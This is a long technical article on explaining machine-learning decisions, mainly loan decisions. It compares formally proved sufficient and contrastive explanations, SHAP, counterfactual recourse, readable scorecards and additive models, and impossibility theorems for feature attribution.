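Neural networks need more computation because the usual encoding gives each neuron an on-off variable, and every extra neuron can double the number of on-off patterns the solver has to consider. This encoding covers networks whose neurons output either zero or a positive weighted sum. Gomes, Ribeiro and colleagues (2026), in *Bound Propagation meets Constraint Simplification*, avoid some of this computation by first calculating a rough range for each output. In their example, a network with two inputs gives one class a score of 1.4 and the other 0.4. When they let the second input vary, the first score must lie between 1.1 and 1.7 and the second between 0.4 and 1.0. The first score is always higher, so the input can be left free and the solver isn't needed. If the ranges had overlapped, the solver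 would have had to check whether the decision could change.

These proofs all require access to the model's internals, so a bank that rents a secret model from a vendor cannot run them itself, though the vendor could.

### Which models a solver can handle

The time needed to compute an explanation depends on the type of model and on how short the explanation must be. A minimal sufficient set stops being sufficient if any feature is removed, but another sufficient set may have fewer features. Finding the smallest sufficient set is harder than finding a minimal one. *Unifying Formal Explanations* (Bassan, Huang and Katz, 2026) collects the known results.

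| Task | One decision tree | Neural network |
|---|---|---|
| A minimal sufficient set | Fast | Each solver query is NP-complete |
| The smallest sufficient set | NP-hard | Harder still (Σ₂ᵖ-hard) |
| The smallest contrastive set | Fast | NP-hard |

"Fast" means in time that grows polynomially with the size of the tree. For NP-hard problems, and for the NP-complete queries in the table, the running time of every known method can grow faster than any polynomial as the model gets larger. Sets of trees, such as random forests and boosted trees, are also hard to explain in this sense.

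These results describe the worst case, and the models businesses ordinarily use can be much easier to explain. Ignatiev and colleagues trained boosted trees on 21 public datasets with up to 60 features and explained 3,755 predictions on a laptop. Finding a sufficient set took 1.5 seconds on average, finding a contrastive set took 0.8 seconds, and every run finished. Their models had 50 shallow trees for each possible answer, fewer than the several hundred trees in the invented bank's model, but a run could take many times longer and still be practical.

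Neural networks reach the limit much sooner. Gomes and colleagues explained the decisions of a network with six layers of eight neurons on 784-pixel images of handwritten digits. Their shortcut reduced the average time per image from nearly eight minutes to about two, although it slowed the work on some smaller networks. *Explaining, Fast and Slow* (2025) speeds up the search by shrinking the network first. A set of features sufficient for the simplified network is also sufficient for the original, but it may be larger than necessary, so the method restores detail to the network step by step until the set is minimal.

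*FAME* (Boumazouza, Elsaleh and colleagues, 2026), a project involving the aircraft maker Airbus, explained a considerably larger network. It has five convolutional layers, which scan an image for patterns, and two ordinary layers, and it sorts colour photographs of 1,024 pixels into ten categories. The researchers believe these are the first formal explanations of such a complex network. Their method calculates an upper limit on the combined effect of many pixels, then frees them to vary as a batch instead of testing them one at a time. The main search took about 32 minutes per image on a data-centre graphics processor. Exact solvers ran out of time or memory, so the researchers could not establish that the sets of pixels left fixed were minimal.

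The guarantee is also much weaker than the one in the loan example. It covers changes of at most 2/255 in each colour value, which is less than 1% of the range and usually invisible. A factory could use such a proof to show that slight noise in part of a photograph won't change its inspection model's decision, but not that this part is irrelevant to the decision.

### A deciding feature with a score of zero

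Sufficient sets can conflict with the attribution scores that most companies use. Létoffé and colleagues show this with a model with three input features. Features 1 and 2 can be 0 or 1, and feature 3 can be 0, 1 or 2.

| | Feature 3 = 0 | Feature 3 = 1 | Feature 3 = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature 1 = 1, feature 2 = 0 or 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Feature 1 = 0, feature 2 = 1 | 7 | 0 | 0 |
| Feature 1 = 0, feature 2 = 0 | 4 | 0 | 0 |

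The case to explain is (1, 1, 2), where the output is 1. Feature 1 settles the output, because the output is 1 whenever feature 1 is 1. Feature 1 is the only sufficient set and the only contrastive set. Yet SHAP scores feature 1 at 0, feature 2 at 1/12 and feature 3 at −1/2.

If all twelve combinations are equally common, SHAP works from these averages:

| Features fixed at the case's values | Average output |
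|---|---|
| None | 17/12 |
| Feature 2 | 5/3 |
| Feature 3 | 1/2 |
| Features 2 and 3 | 1/2 |
| Any set that includes feature 1 | 1 |

Fixing feature 1 first lowers the average from 17/12 to 1, because it rules out the outputs of 7 and 4. Fixing it after feature 3 raises the average from 1/2 to 1. Weighted by how often each order occurs, the four possible steps are

⅓ × (−5/12) + ⅙ × (−2/3) + ⅙ × ½ + ⅓ × ½ = 0

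The increases and decreases cancel exactly. *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) proves that once a set of features settles the output, adding another feature does not change SHAP's average. Features 2 and 3 therefore receive credit or blame only from orders in which they join before feature 1.

Létoffé and colleagues keep the Shapley rule but replace the average with a yes-or-no test:

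*v*(*S*) = 1 if fixing *S* guarantees the output, and 0 otherwise

In the example, a set passes the test only if it contains feature 1. Feature 1 therefore adds 1 in every order and the others add nothing, so the corrected scores are 1, 0 and 0. A feature gets zero under this rule exactly when it belongs to no sufficient set. For the refused loan applicant, the lack of a guarantor completes a sufficient set in four of the six orders, while income and payment record each do so in one, so the corrected scores are 2/3, 1/6 and 1/6.

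SHAP's defenders can reply that it is meant to explain an output relative to an average, not to identify guarantees. The output of 1 is below the average of 17/12, and feature 3 is part of the reason, since cases that share its value average only 1/2. A retailer asks this kind of question when it wants to know why a shop's sales forecast is lower than usual. Létoffé and colleagues call SHAP "misleading" when it gives a zero score to a feature that belongs to a sufficient set, or a nonzero score to one that belongs to none. SHAP was likely to fail that test because it measures something else.

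The reply is weaker when the output is a category. The model in the example is a classifier, so 0, 1, 4 and 7 could be codes for four types of customer. Swapping the codes 4 and 7 would raise feature 1's SHAP score from 0 to 1/12 and change feature 2's from 1/12 to −1/12, even though the model would sort customers as before. The corrected scores would not change. The reply also doesn't help a rejected applicant who reads a score of zero as "this made no difference".

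The two kinds of score disagree much more often on some realistic models than on others. Létoffé and colleagues compared the top five features under each method on ten tabular datasets, using a scale from 0 (no overlap) to 1 (the same ranking). The average was 0.84 on one dataset and 0.05 on another. They report "essentially no correlation", which seems too strong for the datasets with the highest averages. For complex models, their software checks the guarantee only against a sample of cases, because checking all possible inputs would take too long.

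### Advice on how to get a different answer

A contrastive set names the features to change but leaves out their new values. A *counterfactual* supplies them, as in "With debts of $12,000, you would have got the loan." The usual method is to solve a minimisation problem:

minimise *d*(*x*, *x*′) subject to *f*(*x*′) ≠ *f*(*x*)

Here *x*′ is the changed application and *d* measures its distance from the real one. The advice depends on the choice of *d*. If *d* counts the features that change, the refused applicant's nearest counterfactual is to find a guarantor, which changes one feature, while a higher income and a clean record change two. If *d* measures effort, the higher income and clean record might be nearer for someone who would struggle to find a guarantor.

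Software often returns an application that gets a different decision without proving that it is the nearest to the original. Ignatiev and colleagues ran three well-known tools on their 3,755 predictions and compared the tools' output with contrastive sets from a solver.

| Method (boosted trees) | Average number of features changed |
|---|---|
| Solver | 2.0 |
| DiCE | 2.3 |
| Growing Spheres | 3.5 |
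| Wachter and colleagues' method | 20.6 |

The last method also failed to find any valid counterfactual in about 8% of cases. A list of twenty changes, even one that would work, is of little use to a customer who could have succeeded with one or two. The solver's sets are minimal but not always the smallest, and DiCE changed fewer features in about 13% of cases. DiCE was also about four times as fast as the solver on these models, so a lender that only wants a short, workable suggestion may not need a proof.

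Finding all the nearest counterfactuals takes much more computation. Ignatiev and colleagues tried to list every counterfactual that changed the fewest possible features. The search reached its five-minute limit in 428 cases. In the others, there were typically 19 equally near counterfactuals, and one case had 17,697.

A change to only a few features can still be large. A contrastive set lets a feature take any value in its range, so a set containing only "income" could require changing it to $900,000. Ignatiev and colleagues point out that the solver can also minimise the size of the change.

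Even a small change can be useless as advice. The nearest approved application might require the applicant to be younger, or it might describe a 40-year-old with 30 years in the same job and no employment history. A lender can prevent this by adding constraints to the minimisation. To keep advice *actionable*, it can forbid changes to age and allow time in the job only to increase. To keep it *plausible*, it can require the changed application to resemble those of real customers. Each constraint rules out some changes, and for some applicants none may remain. The lender can then only tell them that nothing within their control would have changed the decision.

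A counterfactual describes one exact set of inputs, but applicants' circumstances change while they follow the advice. If the applicant in the first section spends six months paying off debt, her time in her current job will rise from 14 months to 20. The counterfactual holds that time fixed at 14 months, so it does not guarantee her a loan at 20.

Ignatiev and colleagues deal with this by also listing what has to stay the same. Suppose the lender with the guarantor rule gets another applicant, who has a high income, missed payments and no guarantor. Clearing her record will get her approved if her income stays high, whether or not she finds a guarantor. Finding a guarantor is the safer plan because it will get her approved whatever happens to her income and record. The average explanation had two features to change on both the boosted trees and small neural networks. It had eight to keep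 the same on the trees and about 21 on the networks, which few customers could manage or even remember.

Retraining the model can also invalidate the advice. Suppose a bank's records show that people with savings accounts rarely default, so the bank advises rejected applicants to open one. Thousands do, but an empty account doesn't help them repay. When the bank retrains its model on the new records, savings accounts no longer predict repayment, and the model rejects people who followed the bank's advice. Advice that improves someone's ability to repay, such as clearing an expensive debt, should be more likely to remain valid after retraining.

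*Performative Validity of Recourse Explanations* (2025) makes this a formal requirement. Advice is *performatively valid* if everyone who would get a favourable decision from the original model by following it would also get one from the updated model, however much of the new training data comes from people who followed the advice. A proof about the current model cannot establish performative validity. A bank could promise to honour its advice for a fixed period, which would protect the customer even if the model changed.

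### Long sets, impossible people and rival reasons

Sufficient sets are often too long to be useful. They averaged 9 features on the boosted trees and 20 on the small neural networks, from datasets that averaged 27. Boumazouza and colleagues' explanations for photographs contained more than half of the pixels. The guarantee must hold for every combination of the other features' values, so one unusual exception can force another feature into the set.

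One remedy is to accept a high probability instead of a certainty. The set then only has to satisfy

Pr( *f*(*z*) = *f*(*x*) | *z* agrees with *x* on *S* ) ≥ δ

where *z* is a case drawn at random and δ might be 95%. This brings back a problem that SHAP has, because someone must choose the population of cases. It also makes the search harder. With a strict guarantee, fixing another feature can never do harm, but with a probability it can. Take the applicant with a high income, missed payments and no guarantor, and suppose that all eight combinations of features are equally common. Among people with no guarantor, the lender refuses 75%. Among people with no guarantor *and* a high income, it refuses only 50%. Partly for this reason, finding even a minimal set is NP-hard for a single decision tree, though the strict version is fast.

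Bassan and colleagues prove that the difficulty largely disappears when we ask which features are enough to determine the model's decisions on average across all applicants, which is closer to the validator's question. Adding a feature to a set can never make the set worse at determining decisions on average. When a fixed dataset stands in for the population, software can find a minimal set in polynomial time, even for a neural network.

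*Concept-Based Abductive and Contrastive Explanations for Behaviors of Vision Models* (Canizales, Gopinath and colleagues, 2026) explains how networks classify photographs using concepts that people recognise instead of pixels. The method erases concepts from a network's internal representation of an image and checks whether the network's answer changes. In one case, "harbour" alone was sufficient for the network to recognise a ship, which would be a concern if it were used at sea. These explanations are short, but they aren't proofs about the image. They depend on how cleanly the method can erase a concept, and on the assumption that restoring a concept never turns the network away from its original answer.

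A sufficient set also guarantees only the decision, not the model's confidence in it. An applicant with an estimated default risk of 60% might receive a set of reasons that guarantees only a risk of at least 20%, the bank's cutoff. The same reasons could then apply to someone who barely exceeded the cutoff. Chagas and colleagues calculate the lowest confidence that an explanation allows and let the user require a higher minimum. They report that this requirement makes explanations only modestly longer.

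Another difficulty is that a sufficient set must guarantee the decision whatever the other features are, even for impossible combinations such as a 19-year-old with 30 years in the same job. If the model would approve such a person, the solver has to add a feature to the explanation to exclude them. Contrastive sets can also rely on impossible combinations. Researchers can give the solver rules about which combinations are possible, which shortens sufficient sets.

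Checking only the combinations that appear in the company's records can produce false explanations. The removals firm's model recommends every man and no women, and everyone in its records who lifts well is a man. Over all possible candidates, being male is the only sufficient set for a man who lifts well. Over the recorded candidates, lifting well is also sufficient, so the corrected scores would be ½ for sex and ½ for lifting, even though the model ignores lifting. SHAP with realistic replacement produced the same error.

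Finally, one decision can have several correct explanations. The refused applicant's letter could cite her low income and lack of a guarantor, or her missed payments and lack of a guarantor. Each pair is provably sufficient for the refusal, and the order in which the software tests the features determines which one she gets. As with SHAP's comparison groups, a lender could pick the less awkward explanation. Listing every sufficient set would avoid this problem, but a large model may have too many. The lender could instead report only the features that appear in all of them, which in her case is the lack of a guarantor.

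### Whether people understand proved explanations

Ignatiev, Gomes, Boumazouza and their colleagues judge explanations by how quickly software finds them and how short they are. Neither measure shows whether a reader draws the right conclusion. Suppose the refused applicant is told that "missed payments and no guarantor settle the decision whatever your income". She could easily conclude that her income doesn't matter. If she then clears her record, the lender will refuse her again, partly because of her low income.

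Bassan and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which people predicted a model's answers better from statements of the form "if these conditions hold, the model gives this answer" than from lists of scores. One of the methods they cite is Anchors, by the developers of LIME. Gomes and colleagues point out that Anchors doesn't guarantee that its conditions always produce the answer. These results support the format of a sufficient set, but they can't show that the proof gives the reader any further help.

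*Critical Empirical Study on Black-box Explanations in AI* (2021) tested counterfactuals, also without proofs, against Shapley scores and against showing people the algorithm itself. In its preliminary results, counterfactuals helped people see how to get a different outcome, but did not significantly improve understanding compared with no explanation. They also made people worse at generalising to other cases, possibly by drawing attention to the few features that could change. People who saw Shapley scores wrongly believed they knew how to change the outcome, as the loan officer did with "debt +5".

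Examples near the model's decision boundary may help people who need to understand the model as a whole. *Predictability and Comprehensibility in Post-Hoc XAI Methods* (2023) tested LIME and SHAP on users and found that SHAP's explanations were significantly harder to understand for cases near that boundary. Users predicted the model's behaviour significantly better when they also saw explanations of counterfactual cases and of cases the model got wrong, especially with LIME. A loan officer in training might learn more from several contrasting applications than from a proved explanation of one.

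## Using a model simple enough to read

Most of the methods described so far start from a model that people cannot read. A bank can avoid this problem by deploying a readable model, whose calculation serves as the explanation.

### Scorecards, trees and curves

Scorecards often come with a conversion from points to risk. Suppose the bank in the first section uses this one for its scorecard:

risk = 1 / (1 + e^(4.4 − 0.4 × points))

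| Points | 0 | 3 | 5 | 6 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Estimated risk of default | 1% | 4% | 8% | 12% | 23% | 31% |

The applicant's score of 8 means a risk of 23%. Six points come from her two missed payments and 2 from debts above a third of her income. If she paid off $4,000, her debts would be exactly a third of her income, her score would fall to 6, below the cutoff of 7, and the bank would lend to her. The loan officer who misread "debt +5" would have got this right by subtracting 2 from 8.

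Rudin describes a short, or *sparse*, decision tree that predicts whether someone will be arrested within two years. It predicts an arrest for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and for anyone with more than three. It predicts no arrest for everyone else. On data from Broward County, Florida, these three rules were about as accurate as COMPAS, which uses more than 130 factors.

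People once wrote such models by hand, but software now learns them from data by solving

minimise (share of past cases misclassified) + λ × (number of rules)

If λ is 0.01, the software adds a rule only if it cuts the error by at least one percentage point. For scorecards, the software uses a different measure of error and restricts the points to whole numbers, for example from −10 to 10. These problems are computationally hard in the worst case. Older tree software took a shortcut by choosing one question at a time, and Rudin warns that the resulting tree might use 200 conditions where five would be enough. The program that produced the arrest rules found the best possible list in under a minute.

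A *generalized additive model* (GAM) replaces points with curves:

log( *p* / (1 − *p*) ) = β₀ + *f*₁(*x*₁) + *f*₂(*x*₂) + … + *f*_d(*x*_d)

Here *p* is the risk of default, β₀ is a constant, and each *f* is a curve that the software learns for one feature. Suppose the constant is −3.0 and the applicant's values add 1.1 for missed payments, 0.5 for debt, 0.3 for time in job and −0.1 for income. The total is −1.2, which converts to a risk of 23%. A clerk can see how clearing the applicant's debt would change the risk by reading the debt curve at zero. If the curve's value there is −0.2, the total falls to −1.9 and the risk to 13%.

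This works because the debt curve is the same for everyone. If debt matters more for people on low incomes, the model needs a term for the pair:

log( *p* / (1 − *p*) ) = β₀ + Σ *f*ᵢ(*x*ᵢ) + Σ *f*ᵢⱼ(*x*ᵢ, *x*ⱼ)

Each pair term is a surface, which people usually view as a heat map. A widely used model of this kind is the *explainable boosting machine* (EBM), which builds its curves by cycling through the features and making repeated corrections.

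### Rudin's argument

Rudin argues that high-stakes decisions should use models simple enough to read. She starts from the premise that a post-hoc explanation will be wrong about the model somewhere, an error people avoid when they can read the model itself.

Her next premise is that black boxes cause mistakes that explanations don't fix. COMPAS ignores the seriousness of the current charge, and a judge who cannot see the calculation may not know to consider the charge separately. Longer forms are also more likely to contain typing errors. If staff mistype 1% of entries, about 73% of forms with 130 entries will contain at least one mistake.

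She claims that complex models are rarely much more accurate than simple ones on tables of meaningful features. When she worked on predicting electrical failures in New York City, the algorithms differed in performance by at most 1%. Reading the results helped her team correct the data, which improved the predictions more than changing the algorithm did. In the 2018 credit-risk contest, the organisers told entrants to build a black box and explain it. One team instead entered an additive model, which was as accurate as the black boxes and won a prize.

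Her last premise is that readable models take more expertise and computing time to build, but she considers this extra work small compared with the harm a flawed model can do in a court or hospital. She concludes that nobody should deploy a black box for certain high-stakes decisions if an equally accurate readable model exists. She also suggests a weaker rule, which would require companies that introduce black boxes to report how accurate readable models are on the same task. A bank could already ask its vendors for these figures.

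### Why a simple, accurate model might exist

The statistician Leo Breiman observed that many different models often fit the same data about equally well, and called this the *Rashomon effect*. *Can we Agree?* (2023) defines the set of near-best models as

*R* = { *f* in *F* : *L*(*f*) ≤ *L*(*f**) + ε }

where *F* is the collection of models under consideration, *L* is the error, *f** is the best model and ε is the extra error the company will accept. If the best model is wrong 10% of the time and ε is one percentage point, the set contains every model that is wrong at most 11% of the time.

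Rudin argues that if the set of models nearly as accurate as the best one is large, it probably contains a simple model. *On the Existence of Simpler Machine Learning Models* (Semenova, Rudin and Parr, 2019) gives conditions that guarantee this. Suppose every complex model has a simple one within a small distance δ, meaning that the two behave almost alike. Then any ball of radius δ that lies wholly inside the set contains a simple model. If four separate balls fit inside, the set contains at least four simple models.

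Noise in the data makes the set of well-performing models larger. People default because of illnesses and layoffs that no application form records, so even the best model makes many errors. In *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma*, Rudin (2025) explains that noise makes complex models perform worse on new cases, which pushes analysts towards simpler kinds of model. A larger share of those simpler models then performs about equally well.

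*Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) suggests running several very different algorithms on the same data as an easy check. If they score about the same, the set of models that perform almost as well as the best one is probably large, and a simple model is worth looking for.

The theory is a good reason to look for a readable model, but it does not guarantee that a particular bank will find one. It relies heavily on the assumption that a simple model lies close to every complex one, which a bank can't easily check. The choice of ε also matters, since one percentage point may be trivial to a small lender and worth millions to a large one.

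Breiman thought that accuracy generally required complexity. Bruce Hoadley, who designed credit scores at Fair Isaac, told him in 2001 that this did not match his experience. Hoadley's models performed equally well with 27 to 36 features, and his large scorecard slightly outperformed a neural network with 2,000 weights. Breiman replied that Fair Isaac was an exception.

### Measured gaps in accuracy

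Business leaders often assume that opaque algorithms are inherently better, according to the BCG Henderson Institute. *TabArena* (Erickson, Purucker and colleagues, 2025) provides a public benchmark that allows a direct comparison. Its 51 datasets include records of credit, insurance and customer churn. Each model gets an Elo rating, as in chess, and a model rated 400 points above another should beat it about 91% of the time. *TabAbax* (Cheng, Gao and colleagues, October 2026) reprints the leaderboard.

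| Model | All 51 datasets | Predicting categories (38) | Predicting quantities (13) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best tabular foundation model | 1,957 | 1,929 | 2,395 |
| CatBoost (boosted trees) | 1,400 | 1,400 | 1,521 |
| EBM | 1,254 | 1,302 | 1,150 |
| Linear model | 988 | 1,070 | 435 |

A *tabular foundation model* is a large neural network trained on many tables, often artificial ones, that can make predictions about a new table without retraining. The other three ratings are for tuned models that combine several versions, and combining versions makes an EBM harder to read. A tuned EBM that didn't combine versions scored 1,220 overall.

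By these ratings, CatBoost should beat the EBM on about 64% of category tasks, such as predicting who will default, and 89% of quantity tasks, such as forecasting a price. A lender predicting defaults therefore has less to lose by using a readable model than a retailer forecasting sales. The best foundation model should beat the EBM on about 97% of category tasks. Rudin wrote in 2025 that complex neural networks had made no progress on many noisy problems. That claim is harder to defend now that they lead a benchmark with so much noisy business data.

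Elo ratings reflect how often a model wins, not by how much. The leaderboard also estimates that the best available method would reduce the EBM's error by an average of 21% and CatBoost's by 17%. The gap between these two is modest, and both are well behind the newest models.

Results on single tasks vary. *Target leakage, not model class, explains reported accuracy in survey-based cardiovascular screening* (2026) reports scores of 0.8430 for an EBM, 0.8439 for CatBoost and 0.8440 for the foundation model TabICL. These differences are too small to matter in practice. The EBM took 0.1 seconds to score 88,413 people, while TabICL took 19 minutes.

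*Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce* (2026) found a larger gap, with an AUC of 0.917 for its black box and 0.900 for its additive model. (AUC is the chance that a model gives a higher score to a random person who has the outcome, such as defaulting on a loan, than to a random person who doesn't.) The paper considers this a real drop in performance and favours keeping the black box and explaining it, because the explanations lost little of what the additive model would have shown.

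The choice of readable model can greatly affect results. In *XNNTab* (2025), logistic regression, a linear model for predicting categories, scored 0.701 on one dataset, against 0.716 for the boosted-tree program XGBoost. On another dataset, it scored 0.476 against XGBoost's 0.942, while a decision tree reached 0.844. A company that tries only a linear model could wrongly conclude that it needs a black box. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (Billa, Orlandi and colleagues, 2026) compared readable methods on 216 datasets. EBMs were among the best at predicting quantities, but no method was consistently best at predicting categories, so a lender should try several.

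Readable models may lose less accuracy when conditions change. Dimitriadis, Machlanski and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking GA2Ms*, built an additive model with pair terms that ranked 11th of 29 models at predicting quantities and 7th of 32 at predicting categories. When they removed whole regions of the data from training and tested on those regions, the model's accuracy fell less than that of LightGBM, a boosted-tree program, on 18 of 22 datasets. They chose the regions to be hard to predict, so the advantage might be smaller under ordinary changes in a bank's customers.

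### Images, text and language models

Rudin's argument is much weaker for images and text. A photograph of a chair always shows a chair, so there is little of the noise that lets many models perform equally well. She accepts that very complex neural networks dominate these tasks. Individual pixels mean nothing to a reader, so a short list of them would not help.

Some image models are partly readable. Rudin describes a network that identifies a bird by comparing parts of the photograph with parts of training photographs, such as a typical sparrow's head or throat, and adding up the similarities. It was about as accurate as the ordinary networks it was based on. People can see which parts it matched, but another neural network still calculates the similarity.

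Nobody has found a readable form for large language models. Moshkovitz and colleagues, who include Rudin, prefer readable models where they are feasible, but say post-hoc methods are often the only tools available for language models. An insurer could use a language model to extract facts from a claim, then use a scorecard to decide the claim, but only the scorecard would be readable.

Secrecy is another obstacle. Rudin points out that vendors profit from hiding their formulas, and that COMPAS would probably be readable if its owner published it. Some companies fear that customers will game a published model. She replies that if a credit score is well designed, people should have to become better borrowers to raise it. Her argument is reasonable for lending but less so for fraud detection, where criminals could use a published rule to avoid getting caught.

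### How people misread readable models

People may not use a readable model well. In a trial at a fashion company, staff did worse with the readable algorithm. People may also draw false conclusions from a readable model's formula.

Correlated features are one cause. Suppose customers who miss card payments nearly always miss the same number of loan payments. Let *a* be the missed card payments and *b* the missed loan payments. Three scorecards then fit the bank's records almost equally well:

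- 2*a* + 2*b*
- 4*a*
- 6*a* − 2*b*

If *a* is the number of missed card payments and *b* is the number of missed loan payments, the formulas 2*a* + 2*b*, 4*a* and 6*a* − 2*b* give the same score whenever *a* = *b*. But a reader would conclude from 4*a* that missed loan payments are harmless, and from 6*a* − 2*b* that they are a good sign. An unusual applicant with two missed loan payments and no missed card payments would score 4, 0 or −4, depending on the formula. Software that penalises extra features would tend to choose 4*a*. The Rashomon effect therefore makes a simple model easier to find, but it also makes it risky to treat that model as an explanation of why people default. Rudin agrees that a readable model need not describe causes.

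A model can also have too many terms. With 24 features, an additive model that includes every pair has 24 curves and 276 surfaces. Rudin cites research suggesting that people can hold only about seven items in mind at once. Koike (2026), in *BAM*, argues that the surfaces in EBMs and similar models are often too irregular for practitioners to interpret or check against what they know. He restricts each surface to a simple bump and finds accuracy on six datasets comparable to that of standard additive models and close to that of models with unrestricted pairs. Some irregularities may mean nothing. Dimitriadis and colleagues found sharp bends in regions where their model had no data. They plot the data points over each curve so readers can see which parts the data support.

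A clear formula is of little use if its features are obscure. A scorecard might add 4 points for "customer segment C", a label assigned by another company's secret model. A clerk could check the addition but could not tell the applicant why she was in segment C or how to leave it.

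## What theorems say explanations cannot reveal

The loan officer in the first section read "debt +5" as the effect of clearing the debt. Better instructions might have prevented that mistake, but the officer still could not have found the right answer from the scores alone. Researchers have proved that common explanations do not narrow down the answers to some questions about a model, however skilled the reader is.

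### Opposite models with the same score

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) studies attribution methods that are complete and linear. A method is *complete* if its scores add up to the difference between the model's output and its average output over the comparison group, which is the efficiency property of Shapley values. A method is *linear* in the paper's sense if each feature's score depends only on that feature's curve whenever the model is a sum of one curve per feature. SHAP has both properties, and so do integrated gradients if the model is smooth enough.

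For a model that adds up curves, these properties allow only one score for feature *j*:

φⱼ = *f*ⱼ(*x*ⱼ) − (average of *f*ⱼ over the comparison group)

Bilodeau and colleagues ask whether such scores can answer two kinds of questions. The first kind is about *recourse*, meaning what a person could change to get a better result. For example, would a higher income raise or lower the model's output for this applicant? The second kind is about *spurious features*, which a model should ignore. For example, does the output change at all when a watermark on an X-ray changes?

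Suppose an applicant earns $50,000, and the comparison group has equal numbers of people earning $20,000, $50,000 and $80,000. Income could contribute to the model's approval output for her in either of these ways.

| Income | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| $20,000 | 0.0 | 0.4 |
| $45,000 | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| $50,000 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| $55,000 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| $80,000 | 0.7 | 0.3 |

Both curves average 0.4 over the comparison group, so her income gets a score of +0.1 under both models. But earning $5,000 more would help her under model A and hurt her under model B.

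Her score also depends on the model's outputs for people unlike her. If model A gave people on $20,000 an output of 0.3 instead of 0, the average would rise to 0.5 and her income would score zero, even though the outputs for her and everyone with a similar income would be unchanged.

The proof generalises this trick. For any behaviour near the applicant and any score, one can adjust the curve further away until the average produces that score. This requires someone in the comparison group to be outside the range near the applicant, and a class of models flexible enough to combine the chosen behaviour with straight lines elsewhere, such as ordinary neural networks.

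Now suppose someone uses a rule to decide from the scores whether more income helps. Let *p* be the rule's lowest chance of being right across all the models in which it helps, and *q* its lowest chance across all the models in which it doesn't. The theorem is that

*p* + *q* ≤ 1

Tossing a coin (½ + ½) and always answering "it helps" (1 + 0) both give a total of 1, and no rule based on complete and linear scores can guarantee a higher total. The proof covers SHAP with independent replacement. Bilodeau and colleagues expect a similar result for realistic replacement but have not proved one.

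People use SHAP to answer questions like these, although its defenders can again reply that it only explains how a case differs from a comparison group. Bilodeau and colleagues cite a study of cancer trials that took Shapley values near zero to mean that an entry requirement had no effect on the measured survival benefit.

They also tested the methods on neural networks, training ten on each of five tabular datasets, including one on credit approval, and three image datasets. They then checked the scores against what happened when they changed one feature at a time. SHAP and integrated gradients did about as well as guessing in almost every test. Plain gradients and LIME, which look only at the model's behaviour near the case being explained, sometimes did much better on the tabular data. On images, every method did about as well as guessing.

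### Running the model again

The bank can find out what an extra $5,000 would do by running the model again with $55,000. Model A returns 0.6 and model B returns 0.4. This works better than reading the scores because it measures the change directly, while a score mixes the model's behaviour near the applicant with its behaviour everywhere else.

Checking whether a model responds to a feature at all takes more runs, because the output might be flat at one value and jump at another. Bilodeau and colleagues propose trying *n* random values. If the output can change by at most *L* per unit of the feature, their formula for the chance of detecting a change of at least ε within a range of width δ is

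1 − (1 − 2ε / (*L*δ))ⁿ

If *L* = 1, the range is 5% and the output changes by 1%, five runs have a 92% chance of detecting the change. If ten features can vary together, a chance above 90% requires roughly 20,000 runs, because the number of runs needed grows exponentially with the number of features. An ordinary credit model could still complete these runs quickly.

The bank has to decide what it wants to know before it runs anything. The applicant usually can't run the model, so she depends on the bank to ask the right question or give her a tool for trying out changes.

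### Advice that jumps and rankings that flip

Many people want explanations to be *robust*, meaning that nearly identical applicants get nearly identical explanations. *Attribution-based Explanations that Provide Recourse Cannot be Robust* (Fokkema, de Heide and van Erven, 2022) proves that, in general, no single attribution method can both be robust and always point people towards a change that would help them.

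Suppose a lender offers small loans up to $10,000 and secured loans from $20,000, and refuses requests in between. Someone who asks for $14,000 should ask for less, and someone who asks for $16,000 should ask for more. If a positive score means "ask for more" and a negative score means "ask for less", a robust score must pass through zero somewhere between these two requests, because it can't jump. An applicant at that point gets no recommendation, even though asking for either less or more could succeed. Fokkema and colleagues suggest allowing several explanations, which would let the lender tell this person about both options.

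Retraining causes a similar conflict. *The Attribution Impossibility* (Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads, 2026) considers overall rankings of features when some are strongly correlated, as income and the debt-to-income ratio often are. One training run may produce a model that relies more on income, and the next may produce one that relies more on the ratio. A ranking that places one of these features above the other must then either change between runs or be wrong about one of the models. The only way to avoid this is to rank the two features as tied. Caraker and colleagues found unstable rankings in 68% of 77 public datasets. They recommend averaging the scores of at least 25 retrained models, which gives a steadier ranking, but that ranking no longer describes the one model the bank uses.

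### What an explanation rules out

Günther and colleagues ask whether an explanation reveals anything about the model's *other* predictions. Their definition works by elimination.

1. Start with every model that the recipient considers possible, such as all decision trees.
2. Remove the models that give this applicant a different prediction.
3. Remove the models that would give her a different explanation.

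The explanation is *informative* if step 3 can rule out some pattern of predictions for other people. In symbols, let *F*₂ and *F*₃ be the models left after steps 2 and 3, and let *S* be a random sample of other applicants. The explanation is informative if, for a large enough sample,

Pr( *F*₃ allows fewer patterns of predictions on *S* than *F*₂ ) > 0

This is a stricter test than faithfulness. "The model estimated 23% because its output was 23%" is perfectly faithful, but it rules out nothing.

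The applicant has debts of $18,000 and an estimated risk of 23%. The bank explains that at her level of debt, risk rises by 1 percentage point per extra $1,000, which is the model's gradient. Both of these models fit that explanation.

| Debt | Model C | Model D |
|---|---|---|
| $10,000 | 15% | 23% |
| $17,990 | 22.99% | 22.99% |
| $18,000 | 23% | 23% |
| $18,010 | 23.01% | 23.01% |
| $26,000 | 31% | 23% |

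The risk predicted by model C rises steadily with debt. Model D predicts a risk of 23% at nearly every level of debt, with a small wiggle around $18,000. If the applicant paid off $8,000, her predicted risk would fall below the bank's 20% cutoff under model C but not under model D. The proof for gradients uses the same construction. It keeps the explained model in a tiny region around the applicant, uses any other model outside that region, and joins the two smoothly.

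The applicant needs a limit on the model's *curvature*, which is how quickly its steepness changes. Limiting the steepness doesn't help, since neither of these models is steep. Günther and colleagues prove similar results for other methods.

| Explanation | Uninformative if the model could be | Informative if the model is known to be |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | Any differentiable function, even with limited steepness | A function with limited steepness and curvature |
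| SHAP (independent replacement) | A decision tree of any depth | A tree of limited depth |
| Anchor that holds for only some of the cases it covers | A tree of any depth | A tree of limited depth |
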